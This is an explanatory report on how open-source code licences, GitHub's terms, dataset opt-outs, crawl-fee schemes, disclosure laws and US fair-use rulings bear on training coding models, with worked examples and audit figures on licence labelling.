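# Licensing Public Code for AI Training and Generation, and Proposals to Charge per Use

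## Public code, open-source licences and coding models

Source code is the text programmers write, which a machine turns into a running program. Much of it is on the open internet, especially on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service. GitHub stores projects in repositories, folders that hold a program's files and the history of every change. Users added more than 121 million repositories in 2025, and 63% of all projects on the service are public, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. However, 81.5% of contributions went to private repositories.

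A coding model is a large language model trained on source code to write or edit code for a user. GitHub Copilot is an early and much-disputed example. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, an opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, Miller (2026) summarised a group of programmers' allegation that Copilot's makers trained it on billions of lines of public code, including every available public repository on GitHub. Programmers had released much of that code under open-source licences. The classic licences don't mention AI because they were written long before such models existed, and people now disagree about how their terms apply to this use.

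### What "public" means

Copyright covers code from the moment someone writes it, without registration or a notice. If the author puts the code on a public web page without a licence, other people may read it but do little else with it. Anyone who copies, distributes or modifies it risks a takedown notice or a lawsuit, as the guidance page *No License* explains, unless an exception to copyright covers the use.

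Code-hosting sites can add permissions to those in a licence. Anyone who makes a GitHub repository public allows other users, under the site's terms of service, to view it and "fork" it, meaning copy it within GitHub. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* warns that, without a licence, the author keeps all other rights. A company may therefore study an unlicensed project and fork it on the site, but it has no permission to build the code into a product.

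GitHub itself gets broader rights. Its terms in force since 27 April 2026 let the company and its affiliates, including Microsoft, train AI models on what users post without paying them. Individual users can opt out of training on their exchanges with Copilot, but the opt-out does not cover code in public repositories. The grant covers only what the user created, and a user who uploads someone else's code must already have the right to do so. If a volunteer uploads a library whose author never joined GitHub, that author has not agreed to these terms. The grant gives other model developers no permission to train, so they must rely on the project's own licence or an exception in copyright law.

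### Permissive and copyleft licences

An open-source licence is the copyright holder's advance permission for anyone to use, change and share the code on stated conditions. *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* (Robertson, 2026) divides these licences into two families by what people must do when they share a changed copy.

Permissive licences (MIT, BSD, Apache) require little more than keeping the notices. A typical example is Go's *MIT License*, found in the files of the programming language Go. It begins with a copyright line naming Marijn Haverbeke "and others" and the year 2017, followed by the same standard text as SPDX's *MIT License*, an entry in a catalogue of licences. The text gives anyone permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense or sell the software, provided that the copyright line and the permission text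 appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software".

Haverbeke's licence lets a company take his code, rewrite part of it and sell the result inside a closed-source product. The company need not pay him, publish its changes or tell him. It only has to include his copyright line and the licence text with the product. This attribution duty is the only condition on using most permissive code.

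The wording is ambiguous in ways that hardly mattered when people copied whole libraries. It doesn't define how much code is a "substantial" portion, so it is unclear whether twelve lines out of two thousand count. Lawyers generally take the condition to apply when someone distributes the code, as Terms.law's *Training on open source code* (2025) does, but the text refers to all copies and doesn't mention distribution.

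Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, add a duty of reciprocity. A hospital that modifies a GPL-covered scheduling program for its own staff, for example, does not have to release its version. The GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* confirms that an organisation may modify such a program and use it internally without releasing it. If the hospital starts selling its version to clinics, it must let them have the modified source code under the GPL, so that they can change it and pass it on. It must also keep the copyright notices and include a copy of the licence. The source must be complete. For a C program, that means the code files, the header files and the scripts that control compilation and installation, according to ifrOSS's *What kind of source code do I have to publish*. The *Source Code Release FAQ*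 of gpl-violations.org grew out of more than sixty successful enforcements.

Neither permissive nor copyleft licences let authors charge a royalty. The MIT licence grants permission free of charge. Under the GPL, an author may charge for handing over a copy but may not require payment from people who got theirs from someone else; the GNU Project holds that such a requirement would make the program non-free. Authors who want a fee for each use by a coding model therefore need new terms, or an argument that the existing terms don't cover that use. The Open Source Definition, which sets the criteria for calling a licence open source, also bars licences from restricting fields of use.

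Changing a project's licence can be slow because each contributor normally owns the copyright in what they wrote. A permissively licensed project can adopt stricter terms for new releases if it keeps the old notices, but a copyleft project with many authors needs their agreement. Mozilla took from 2001 to 2006 to relicense Firefox and related software, according to Open Source Guides' *Understanding the legal implications of open source*.

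### One file's path into a model and out again

Suppose the maintainer of an open-source project publishes a file that converts written dates into numbers. The project is under the MIT License, and the licence text is in the usual place, a separate file called LICENSE at the top of the repository.

A developer of coding models first copies the file into a dataset. Companies seldom publish theirs, but BigCode, an open research collaboration, has published two. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, which contains 3.1 terabytes of code under permissive licences only. For the second, BigCode drew on Software Heritage, a large archive of public source code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that BigCode started with 67.5 terabytes and kept about 3 after cleaning and filtering.

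Part of that reduction comes from deleting duplicates, because programmers copy popular files into thousands of other projects. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes how the builders of the first version of The Stack did this in two passes. They discarded files with identical contents, then found near-copies with MinHash, a technique that gives similar files similar fingerprints. This markedly improved the models. However, the surviving copy may come from a stranger's project rather than the maintainer's, and the LICENSE file is separate from the code file. Unless the collector records the author and licence with each file, deduplication can break the link between the code and its notice before training starts.

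A program called a tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, which are short chunks of characters. The line `def parse_date(text):` might become eight tokens: `def`, `parse`, `_`, `date`, `(`, `text`, `)` and `:`.

In training, the model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that does come next in the file. If the token after `def parse_` is `date` and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39. At 0.9 it would be 0.11. The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty, and then moves on to the next stretch of text. Some coding models are also trained on files with a piece cut out of the middle, so that they learn to fill gaps as well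 as to continue from the end. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) notes that the developers of StarCoder2, the models that BigCode trained on the second dataset, used this method.

After that, the file is no longer used. Its small effect on the weights remains, mixed with the effects of everything else in the dataset. The largest StarCoder2 model has 15 billion weights and was trained on more than 900 billion tokens of text, or about sixty tokens per weight, so the weights cannot hold a full copy of the corpus.

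When a user later types the start of a date function, the model picks a likely next token, appends it, and repeats until the function is finished. The result usually follows patterns common to many files, but sometimes the model has memorised a file and reproduces it closely or exactly. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* gave examples in which Copilot returned their own code "essentially verbatim", and they complained that it came without their names or licence terms. A user who receives such a function has no sign that it belongs to anybody. Developers can help users identify such code by comparing the output with the training data after it is generated. The release of *StarCoder* (2023), the predecessor of StarCoder2, included a tool that helps users find output the model may have copied. This was possible because the training dataset was open.

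### Reading code at run time

A model can also use the maintainer's file without having trained on it. A coding agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search and file access. When asked to fix a bug, it may search a repository, open the date file and place its text in the context window, the stretch of tokens the model processes at one time. This does not change the model's weights, and after the task ends the model can no longer access the text unless someone has stored it.

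Attribution is much easier when an agent fetches code than when a model learns from it in training. The agent's software has the file's name and address, and the licence is usually in a nearby file, so the software could record the source and carry the notice into the new code. After training, nobody can tell from a model's weights where a passage came from. If a maintainer deletes the file or changes its terms, this affects agents that try to fetch it later but not models already trained on the old version. A server can also log each fetch, so an author could in principle charge for each one.

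GitHub may later train on code that Copilot reads for a task. Its terms count the code in a user's workspace as input to its AI features. For individual accounts, the company may train on that input unless the user opts out, even if the code comes from a private repository.

### Four points at which a licence might matter

Collection comes first and involves copying the code. The MIT and GPL licences both permit copying. Code with no licence, or whose owner has reserved all rights, comes with no such permission, so a developer who gathers everything on the public web must rely on a copyright exception for some of it.

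Open-source licences impose little on training, because the developer works on the code in-house and the usual duties begin only when the developer distributes something. Version 3 of the GPL, reprinted as *GNU General Public License (GPL3)*, allows anyone to "make, run and propagate covered works that you do not convey, without conditions" while the licence remains in force. Training may not need permission at all. A licence can bind only people who need it, and the GPL acknowledges the user's rights of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without consent. If training is fair use, the licence's conditions do not apply to it, whichever family of licence covers the code.

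The third point arises when a developer publishes the weights for others to download. If the weights of a model trained on GPL code counted as a copy of that code or as a derivative work (a new work based on it), the developer would be distributing GPL material and would have to provide the source code. According to Terms.law, no court had ruled by December 2025 that the GPL covers a model for this reason. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access avoids the question under the ordinary GPL, but a variant, the Affero GPL, also requires source code for software that people use over a network.

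The text of open-source licences fits a model's output best, because generated code can be a recognisable piece of somebody's program and users do ship it. A model trained only on permissively licensed code will not return GPL code, barring mislabelled files, but it can still return an MIT-licensed function without its notice. Whoever distributes the result is then responsible for including the notice. GitHub's terms require users to work out for themselves whether Copilot's output needs a third-party licence, and to cover the company's costs if their use of the service leads to a claim.

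### What the parties want

Some open-source developers want their names kept on their work, which was the grievance in *Doe v. GitHub*. Others want reciprocity, so that what people build from shared code is shared as well, and others want money. Model developers say they need no permission to learn from public code, and they have allies outside the industry. When the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim over missing notices in September 2026, CCIA, a technology trade association, celebrated in *Doe v. Github* (2026), under a headline crediting the court with saving AI training. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the decision a big win for programmers and internet users. People who use coding models mostly want code they can ship without being bound by someone else's licence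 terms, but they currently bear that risk and can do little to check it.

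## How code is collected for training, and how opt-outs and crawl fees work

A developer can assemble a huge code dataset without visiting the repositories in it. For The Stack v2, BigCode used Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that periodically crawls code-hosting sites and stores what it finds. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, BigCode took the archive's catalogue from 6 September 2023, picked out the GitHub repositories, kept the latest version of each main branch and downloaded the files from the archive's storage. Maintainers would have seen no sign of this in their repositories' traffic. Dataset builders still use the archive. *SWHForest* (2026), which describes a system for curating and searching large code corpora, says the archive made the work possible.

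Most of the problems with opt-outs and crawl fees arise because an author's controls usually cover only one place, such as a GitHub account or a website, while open-source code is stored in many places.

### How The Stack v2 sorted files by licence

BigCode first looked up each repository's licence in GHArchive, a public log of activity on GitHub. The log had no licence for 96.93% of the repositories. For those, BigCode searched for files likely to contain or mention a licence, such as LICENSE, MIT.txt or a README, and ran them through ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts. BigCode then assigned the detected licence to every file under the same path.

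A file's licence label in this dataset is therefore usually guessed from the files around it. In the date-parsing project from the previous section, for example, every file is labelled MIT, including any that a contributor copied from a GPL project.

BigCode then sorted files into permissive, non-permissive and unlicensed. Unlike the first version of The Stack, the second kept unlicensed files as well as permissive ones, but it dropped code under copyleft or commercial licences. BigCode said it left out copyleft code because it was unsure how the copyleft community felt about training and because there was relatively little such code.

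BigCode excluded GPL code and included code with no licence, although the GPL permits copying and a missing licence does not. It was trying to respect what authors probably wanted, but a missing licence is weak evidence of that. The author may have reserved all rights on purpose, forgotten to add a licence, or put it somewhere the scanner didn't look.

After deduplication, the second dataset had 784 million files, up from 181 million in the first, partly because it included unlicensed files. StarCoder2's largest model was trained on 528 million of the 784 million.

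Two cleaning steps also affect attribution. When several files were near-copies, BigCode kept the one from the repository with the most stars and forks, which favours well-known originals over copies. But if a popular product bundles a small library, this rule can still keep the product's copy and drop the original. BigCode also used a model to redact names, email addresses and passwords, which protects privacy but weakens attribution when it removes an author's name.

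### Removal requests

BigCode is unusual in letting authors check for their code and withdraw it. Its "Am I in The Stack" web page takes a GitHub username and lists that person's repositories in the dataset. Under the process that Kocetkov and colleagues set out for the first version, BigCode removes all of an author's public repositories from the next release if the author files a request and proves that the account is theirs.

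Few people have opted out. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes an early BigCode model, reports nine requests by the first deadline, 31 October 2022. Those nine people had 299 repositories. BigCode removed 138 of them, and the other 161 were already outside the dataset because they had no permissive licence. By the time BigCode prepared the data for *StarCoder*, 44 people had opted out. For The Stack v2, BigCode used the social network X to announce the coming training run and took requests until 20 November 2023. It then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, a total of 22,066 files, or fewer than one in 20,000.

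These numbers are weak evidence of consent, since most of the affected authors had probably never heard of the dataset. BigCode lost almost no data by honouring opt-outs, but it might have lost more if a far larger share of authors had known and objected.

The opt-out process also misses a lot of code because it goes by username. It doesn't reach copies of a file in other people's projects, or a contributor's work in repositories they don't own. Kocetkov and colleagues planned to add requests for single files and for contributions to other people's projects. For The Stack v2, BigCode published a Software Heritage identifier for each source file. Software Heritage computes these from a file's contents, so identical copies share one identifier. An opt-out based on identifiers could catch every exact copy, but not edited ones.

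BigCode requires people who download The Stack to use the most recent version, so that they stop using code that has been removed. But a model trained on an older version keeps whatever it learned from that code. Software Heritage tried to address this in October 2023 by publishing conditions for machine learning on its archive. It asks developers to release the resulting models openly, to identify the training data precisely and, where possible, to let authors exclude their code before training starts.

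### Training on openly licensed material only

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested whether a developer could train a model without any unlicensed material. They collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it either in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. For code, they took the openly licensed part of The Stack v2, relying on BigCode's licence detection. They kept repositories with several licences only if all of the licences were open. They then narrowed the code to 15 languages and used classifiers to select educational, well-documented files.

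They trained two models called Comma on this data, each with 7 billion weights. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, and by a wide margin on coding. Those older models, such as the first Llama, were trained on unlicensed text. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests.

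A developer can train a respectable small model on openly licensed data, but it is much less clear whether there is enough of it to train a leading model. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens for the second Comma model, and they suspect that this limited the model's performance.

Permissive licences let the developer copy the code, but their notice condition still applies. Anyone who redistributes the dataset can meet it by including the notices with the files. Kandpal and colleagues note that crediting is much harder for a model's output, because tracing a prediction back to the training examples behind it is still a research problem. A company that ships code generated by Comma is therefore no better able to supply a missing MIT notice than one that ships code generated by Copilot.

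### How far to trust licence labels

All this filtering depends on correct licence labels. For their 2024 paper *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training Datasets*, Katzy, Popescu, van Deursen and Izadi examined 514 million files from code datasets whose builders had selected repositories by licence. About 38 million, or 7%, were exact duplicates of files in a collection of strongly copyleft code. Every dataset they checked had inconsistencies of this kind.

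A work's stated licence can be wrong or unclear. In licence laundering, somebody other than the owner reposts a work under a licence the owner never gave. Other problems are unintentional. Kandpal and colleagues found developers who wrote "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", or who reserved all rights and granted a Creative Commons licence in the same line. They found no reliable way to automate licence checks and often checked sources by hand.

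Two large audits have examined licence labels at a later stage, on the datasets and models that developers share through Hugging Face, the main public site for such files. The newer one, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), followed 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to a GitHub application that used the model. The chains involved 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. The audit then selected the chains in which every link had an MIT, Apache or BSD label, and checked whether each item came with the full licence text and a copyright notice naming an owner.

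| Item with a permissive label | Number checked | Has licence text | Has copyright notice | Has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 items from 15 of the most followed organisations, seven had both. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the design of the two sites explains the gap. GitHub users expect a LICENSE file, while Hugging Face uploaders declare a licence in the description page's metadata.

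Someone who picks "MIT" from a list without including the licence text presumably wants people to use the work. The next user, however, has no notice to pass on. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse may then fall outside the licence, but they leave the legal question open.

They also checked whether existing notices were passed on. Of 58 links from a properly documented dataset to a model, 16 kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from a properly documented model to an application, 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice. Counting the other 1,983 as licence breaches would probably overstate the number. The team identified applications by finding Python code that loads a model by name, and many such programs download the model from Hugging Face when they run. If the application contains no copy of the model, the duty to include the notice may never arise. The test also required the notice's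 exact wording, apart from punctuation and capitals, so a credit in other words counted as missing.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), the older and larger audit, checked whether the licence at one step is compatible with the licence at the next. It covered 364,917 datasets, 1,627,519 models and 136,375 GitHub repositories. It found conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links from datasets to models and 35.5% of 362,424 links from models to applications.

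The higher figure, 35.5%, depends heavily on how licences written for AI are treated. In about 85% of the conflicts between models and applications, the model had an AI licence that limits what people may do with it, and the application had an ordinary permissive licence. The audit counts this as a conflict because most of these AI licences require users to pass the limits on. Under the compatibility table behind the European Commission's licensing tool, which doesn't cover AI licences in this way, the rate fell to 3.2%. The rate for links from datasets to models fell less, from 17.5% to 12.1%. A table from earlier research put both rates below 2%.

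Neither audit examined the source files that coding models train on, and both started from the uploader's label. For ordinary code, the 2026 audit cites earlier work that found 34% of GitHub repositories lack a licence file. A filter based on labels will therefore remove much of the code a developer wants to avoid, but it cannot guarantee that the rest is permissively licensed.

### What GitHub may do with public repositories

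GitHub's terms of April 2026 let it train on its users' own code, so it doesn't need to rely on licence labels for that code. The previous version, from November 2020, had no section on AI, according to a comparison by ConductAtlas. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says the licence from users "now explicitly extends" to affiliates, and presents the words about improving AI models as a clarification. This suggests GitHub thought it already had the right to use the code to improve AI models.

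Users keep their moral rights, which in many countries include the right to be named as author, but they agree not to assert them against GitHub or its affiliates where doing so would interfere with the licence. The licence ends when a user removes the content, unless somebody has forked it. GitHub may transfer the licence to any other company without asking the user.

GitHub's terms do little to stop outsiders from collecting public code. By making a repository public, a user directs GitHub to make it accessible to everyone on the internet, and the terms don't restrict lawful access to it. The one condition applies to companies whose products have at least 700 million monthly users. If such a company collects GitHub content by automated means to train a commercial model, it waives any terms that would stop GitHub from collecting public data from the company's services. Academic research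 is exempt. This condition is the closest the terms come to charging for scraping GitHub, and it gives nothing to the developers who wrote the code.

At about the same time, on 24 April 2026, GitHub also began training on individual subscribers' exchanges with Copilot unless they opt out. The data includes suggestions they accept or edit, the code around the cursor, file names and repository structure. GitHub says that training on similar data from Microsoft employees had already made programmers in several languages more likely to accept Copilot's suggestions. Business and enterprise customers are excluded, and the company does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that nobody has opened with Copilot. An opt-out applies only from the day the user makes it.

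This second change affects people who have never used GitHub. If a maintainer hosts a library on their own server and a Copilot subscriber downloads it and opens it in an editor, the library's code can become part of the subscriber's input. The subscriber, not the maintainer, decides whether to opt out.

In *What's Wrong with GitHub?*, Bachmeyer and Stallman (2026) argue that GitHub's policies undermine software freedom. Stallman founded the GNU Project, which wrote the GPL. Maintainers who agree can move their project to another host, but its forks stay on GitHub, and any copies in archives remain there.

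### Signals to crawlers

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt, placed at the top level of a site, to ask automated visitors to leave certain pages alone. For instance, an owner can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site with the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /`. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. Under the standard, these rules are not a form of access control, so a crawler can ignore them. In the EU such a request may carry legal weight, because copyright owners there can opt their works out of data mining.

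Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply from mid-2023. They also report that sites' robots.txt files often conflict with their terms of service, so even a well-meaning collector is left unsure what the owner wants.

Maintainers can't set robots.txt rules for their own repositories on GitHub, because GitHub writes the single file that covers github.com. Those who run their own servers can write their own robots.txt, but Git, the program used to copy repositories, doesn't read it.

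A robots.txt rule can only allow or refuse. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known licences for text and images, proposed a more detailed vocabulary in June 2025 under the name CC signals. The person in charge of a collection would attach one of four requests to it:

- credit;
- credit and a direct contribution, in money or in kind, to whoever maintains the collection;
- credit and a contribution to the wider community it comes from;
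- credit and openness, meaning that the AI system must itself be open.

The last of these resembles copyleft. Creative Commons expects the signals to work largely through shared norms, much as academic citation does, so they are weaker than a licence condition.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets website owners state how others may use their content and on what payment terms. A group of web companies and publishers launched it in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed in December. The site owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of machine-readable terms. The file can permit or forbid particular uses, such as search, training, or supplying text to a model as it answers a question. It can also set the payment terms: free use, credit only, a voluntary contribution, a one-off purchase, a subscription, a fee for training, a fee per crawl, or a royalty each time the content helps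 a model to answer.

An RSL file states a site's licensing terms but does not enforce them. A site that wants to be paid has to either block crawlers that refuse to pay or take their operators to court.

If open-source authors use an RSL file to request a training fee for MIT-licensed code, the request contradicts the licence, and an AI developer could rely on the licence instead.

### Charging for each crawl

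Blocking and billing need a party that sits between the crawler and the website. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of the web, began testing such a service in July 2025. It works as follows:

1. The crawler requests a page and signs the request with a cryptographic key, which tells Cloudflare which company is asking.
2. Cloudflare checks the site owner's settings. The owner can let that crawler in free, block it or charge it.
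3. If there is a charge, Cloudflare holds back the page and replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
4. The crawler gives up, or repeats the request with a line accepting the price. It can also name the most it will pay in its first request, which saves a step.
5. Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge. It later bills the crawler's operator and pays the site owner.

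Suppose a maintainer hosts a project on their own site, with each of its 2,000 source files on a separate page, and charges crawlers $0.002 a page. A company that crawls the whole site once owes $4. If ten companies each do this every month, the maintainer earns $480 a year.

A collector can avoid most of a per-request crawl fee by using `git clone`, which copies a whole repository, including every past version of every file, in a handful of web requests. At $0.002 a request, that costs about a cent. The maintainer could charge $4 per clone instead, but users and contributors clone repositories too, and automated build systems may clone the same project many times a day. The server would have to tell these apart from dataset builders, who have no reason to identify themselves if they would then be charged.

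Even a perfectly enforced charge for cloning would apply only to the first copy, because open-source licences let anyone who has the code pass it on for free. Other users fork the project on GitHub, volunteers run mirrors (complete copies on other servers), package registries let anyone download released versions, and archives keep copies too. The code in Comma's training data went from GitHub to Software Heritage, then to The Stack v2, and then to the Common Pile. If GitHub had charged for each crawl, Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, would have paid instead of the model developers.

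A per-crawl fee on open-source code is therefore a charge for using somebody's server, which the GPL permits. It can still be worthwhile because some crawlers load code sites page by page and impose costs on the sites. In 2025 the GNOME project, which makes a desktop for Linux, put a computational puzzle in front of its code server to slow crawlers down. A fee also suits material that a clone leaves out, such as bug discussions and documentation websites, and pages that coding agents revisit for the latest version. It won't pay authors for code that a model has already learned from.

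### Laws that would let authors find out

Authors can't opt out of a dataset or ask for payment unless they know an AI developer used their code. Most companies keep their datasets secret, so lawmakers have begun to require some disclosure.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped themselves, by volume of content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains.

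Most programmers will learn very little from this, because a summary that lists github.com doesn't show whether their repository was included. They learn more if the provider names The Stack v2, because they can then look up their username. California has a comparable law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires a general description of the training data, including whether any of it is under copyright, but not a list of works.

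A second California bill, AB 412, would go further by making developers document the copyrighted works they know they trained on and answer owners who ask about their own. Amendments narrowed it to works on file with the US Copyright Office. The Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but the Senate held it over to 2026. Unless the Senate acted by 31 August 2026, the deadline for passing bills in that two-year session, AB 412 has lapsed and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

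The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that developers could not comply because no usable register of works exists. The Copyright Office's records are more like a card catalogue than a database, so a company can't automatically check its training data against them. The burden would fall hardest on small developers, who have no staff to check by hand.

The objection is especially strong for code. Few open-source authors register their work, so the narrower bill would leave most of them out. Those who do register normally submit only the first and last 25 pages of a program's source code, so even a fully searchable register would hold only fragments of most larger programs.

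Developers could answer owners' questions without a register if the law let owners submit the code to search for. For The Stack v2, BigCode offers a username lookup and a page where anyone can paste in text to check whether the same passage is in the data. The page's index takes up about 70 gigabytes, a small fraction of the dataset's size, but it finds only exact matches of fairly long passages. BigCode also runs a full search index of the source code for looser matches. A company that keeps its training data secret could offer the same kind of lookup without publishing the data.

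## Whether copyright law requires permission to train on code

Training a model on a file requires copying it several times. Copyright gives the author control over copying, so the developer needs permission unless an exception covers these copies. If one does, the licence's conditions don't bind the developer at this stage, and only a contract the developer has agreed to could prevent the training.

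In the United States, whether training on code requires permission depends on fair use. Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of 5 November 2026, the courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. *Doe v. GitHub* did not settle the question for code, because the Ninth Circuit ruled only on claims about missing notices. The European Union has a written exception to copyright, but authors can opt out of it.

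A US judge weighs four factors in a fair-use case: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. The copier has to prove that the use was fair. Congress gave the factors no fixed weights, so two judges can disagree on similar facts.

### Cases about copying software

American judges allowed companies to copy whole programs decades before coding models existed. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It bought a console and three Sega cartridges, converted the machine code into a form its engineers could read, and worked out what a cartridge needed to run on the console. It then wrote its own games. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason for it and no other way to study the parts of Sega's programs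 that copyright didn't protect.

Intermediate copying means making copies during development that don't appear in the finished product. It matters for software because copyright protects the way a programmer has written a program, not its underlying method or function. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the Ninth Circuit extended its protection of intermediate copying to a direct rival. Connectix had repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a program that played PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Sony could expect to lose console sales, but the court treated that loss as the result of legitimate competition.

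*Google v. Oracle* (2021) is the only Supreme Court decision on fair use of program code. When Google built Android, it copied about 11,500 lines from Java, a programming platform that Oracle later acquired. These lines were declaring code, which names each ready-made task and tells programmers how to call it. Google wrote its own implementing code, which carries out the tasks. The Court assumed that the lines were under copyright and held, by six votes to two, that Google's use was fair. It reasoned that Google had taken only what let programmers use their existing skills on a new kind of device.

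### The first rulings on AI training

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on language models within two days of each other in June 2025, both in cases about books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. He treated Anthropic's library of more than seven million pirated books as a separate use and held that it was not fair. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and the settlement received approval in July 2026. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) calls the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. It is a poor guide to the price of permission to train, because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training and the remaining claims concerned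 piracy.

Most public code doesn't raise the piracy problem, because its owners put it online for anyone to download. Leaked company source code is the closest equivalent to pirated books. The settlement also paid only for books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office, and few open-source authors register their code.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models. But he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that these authors lost because they made the wrong arguments and presented too little evidence.

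The first appeals court to rule went against the developer, a start-up called Ross that built an AI search engine for lawyers. It competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service, whose editors write headnotes, or short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each posed a legal question, often adapted from a headnote, and listed passages from court opinions graded by how well they answered it. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit on 29 September that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

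Ross's system returned passages from existing judgments and did not write anything itself. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in pending generative AI cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, wants that reasoning applied to generative AI, as the title of its *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) suggests.

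The table shows which side each factor favoured in these six cases.

| Case | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount | Market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* | Copier | Copier | Owner, with little weight | Copier | Fair |
| *Sony v. Connectix* | Copier | Copier | Owner, with little weight | Copier | Fair |
| *Google v. Oracle* | Copier | Copier | Copier | Copier | Fair |
| *Bartz*, training only | Copier | Owner | Copier | Copier | Fair |
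| *Kadrey* | Copier | Owner | Copier | Copier | Fair on the evidence |
| *Ross* | Owner | Copier, slightly | Owner | Owner | Not fair |

The result always matches the purpose and market columns. Those are the factors most open to dispute for code.

### The purpose of a coding model

A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the specific use in dispute shares the original's purpose.

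Alsup and Chhabria both found that training a language model easily met this test. People read books for their stories or information, whereas Anthropic and Meta used books to build systems that write new text. Ross similarly argued that it used headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the Third Circuit allowed that training was "arguably" a slightly different use, then looked at the product the training was for. The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross had used them to build a product that does the same.

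The outcome for a coding model depends on how broadly a judge describes the model's purpose. Suppose a developer trains a model on the date-parsing library from earlier. The library does one job inside other programs, while the model writes all kinds of software on request, so under a broad description the training looks as transformative as it did in *Bartz*. But when a user asks for a date converter, the model produces code that does the library's job, and a judge who focuses on that request will see a resemblance to *Ross*.

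The broad description seems better for a general-purpose model. Ross took material from one company to replace that company's product, and it ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw. A developer that trains on millions of projects isn't trying to replace any one of them. The analogy with Ross would be much closer if a company trained on a rival's library of website components and sold a tool for generating them.

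A related dispute is whether a model's output should count against a finding that its training was fair use. Judge Eumi Lee in California is hearing a case on this question, in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying 499 song lyrics, both in training and in Claude's answers. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) summarises the company's position that *Warhol* requires a judge to assess training separately from output, and that users are responsible for any lyrics the model produces. On that view, training a coding model could still be fair use even if the model sometimes infringes by returning someone's function word for word.

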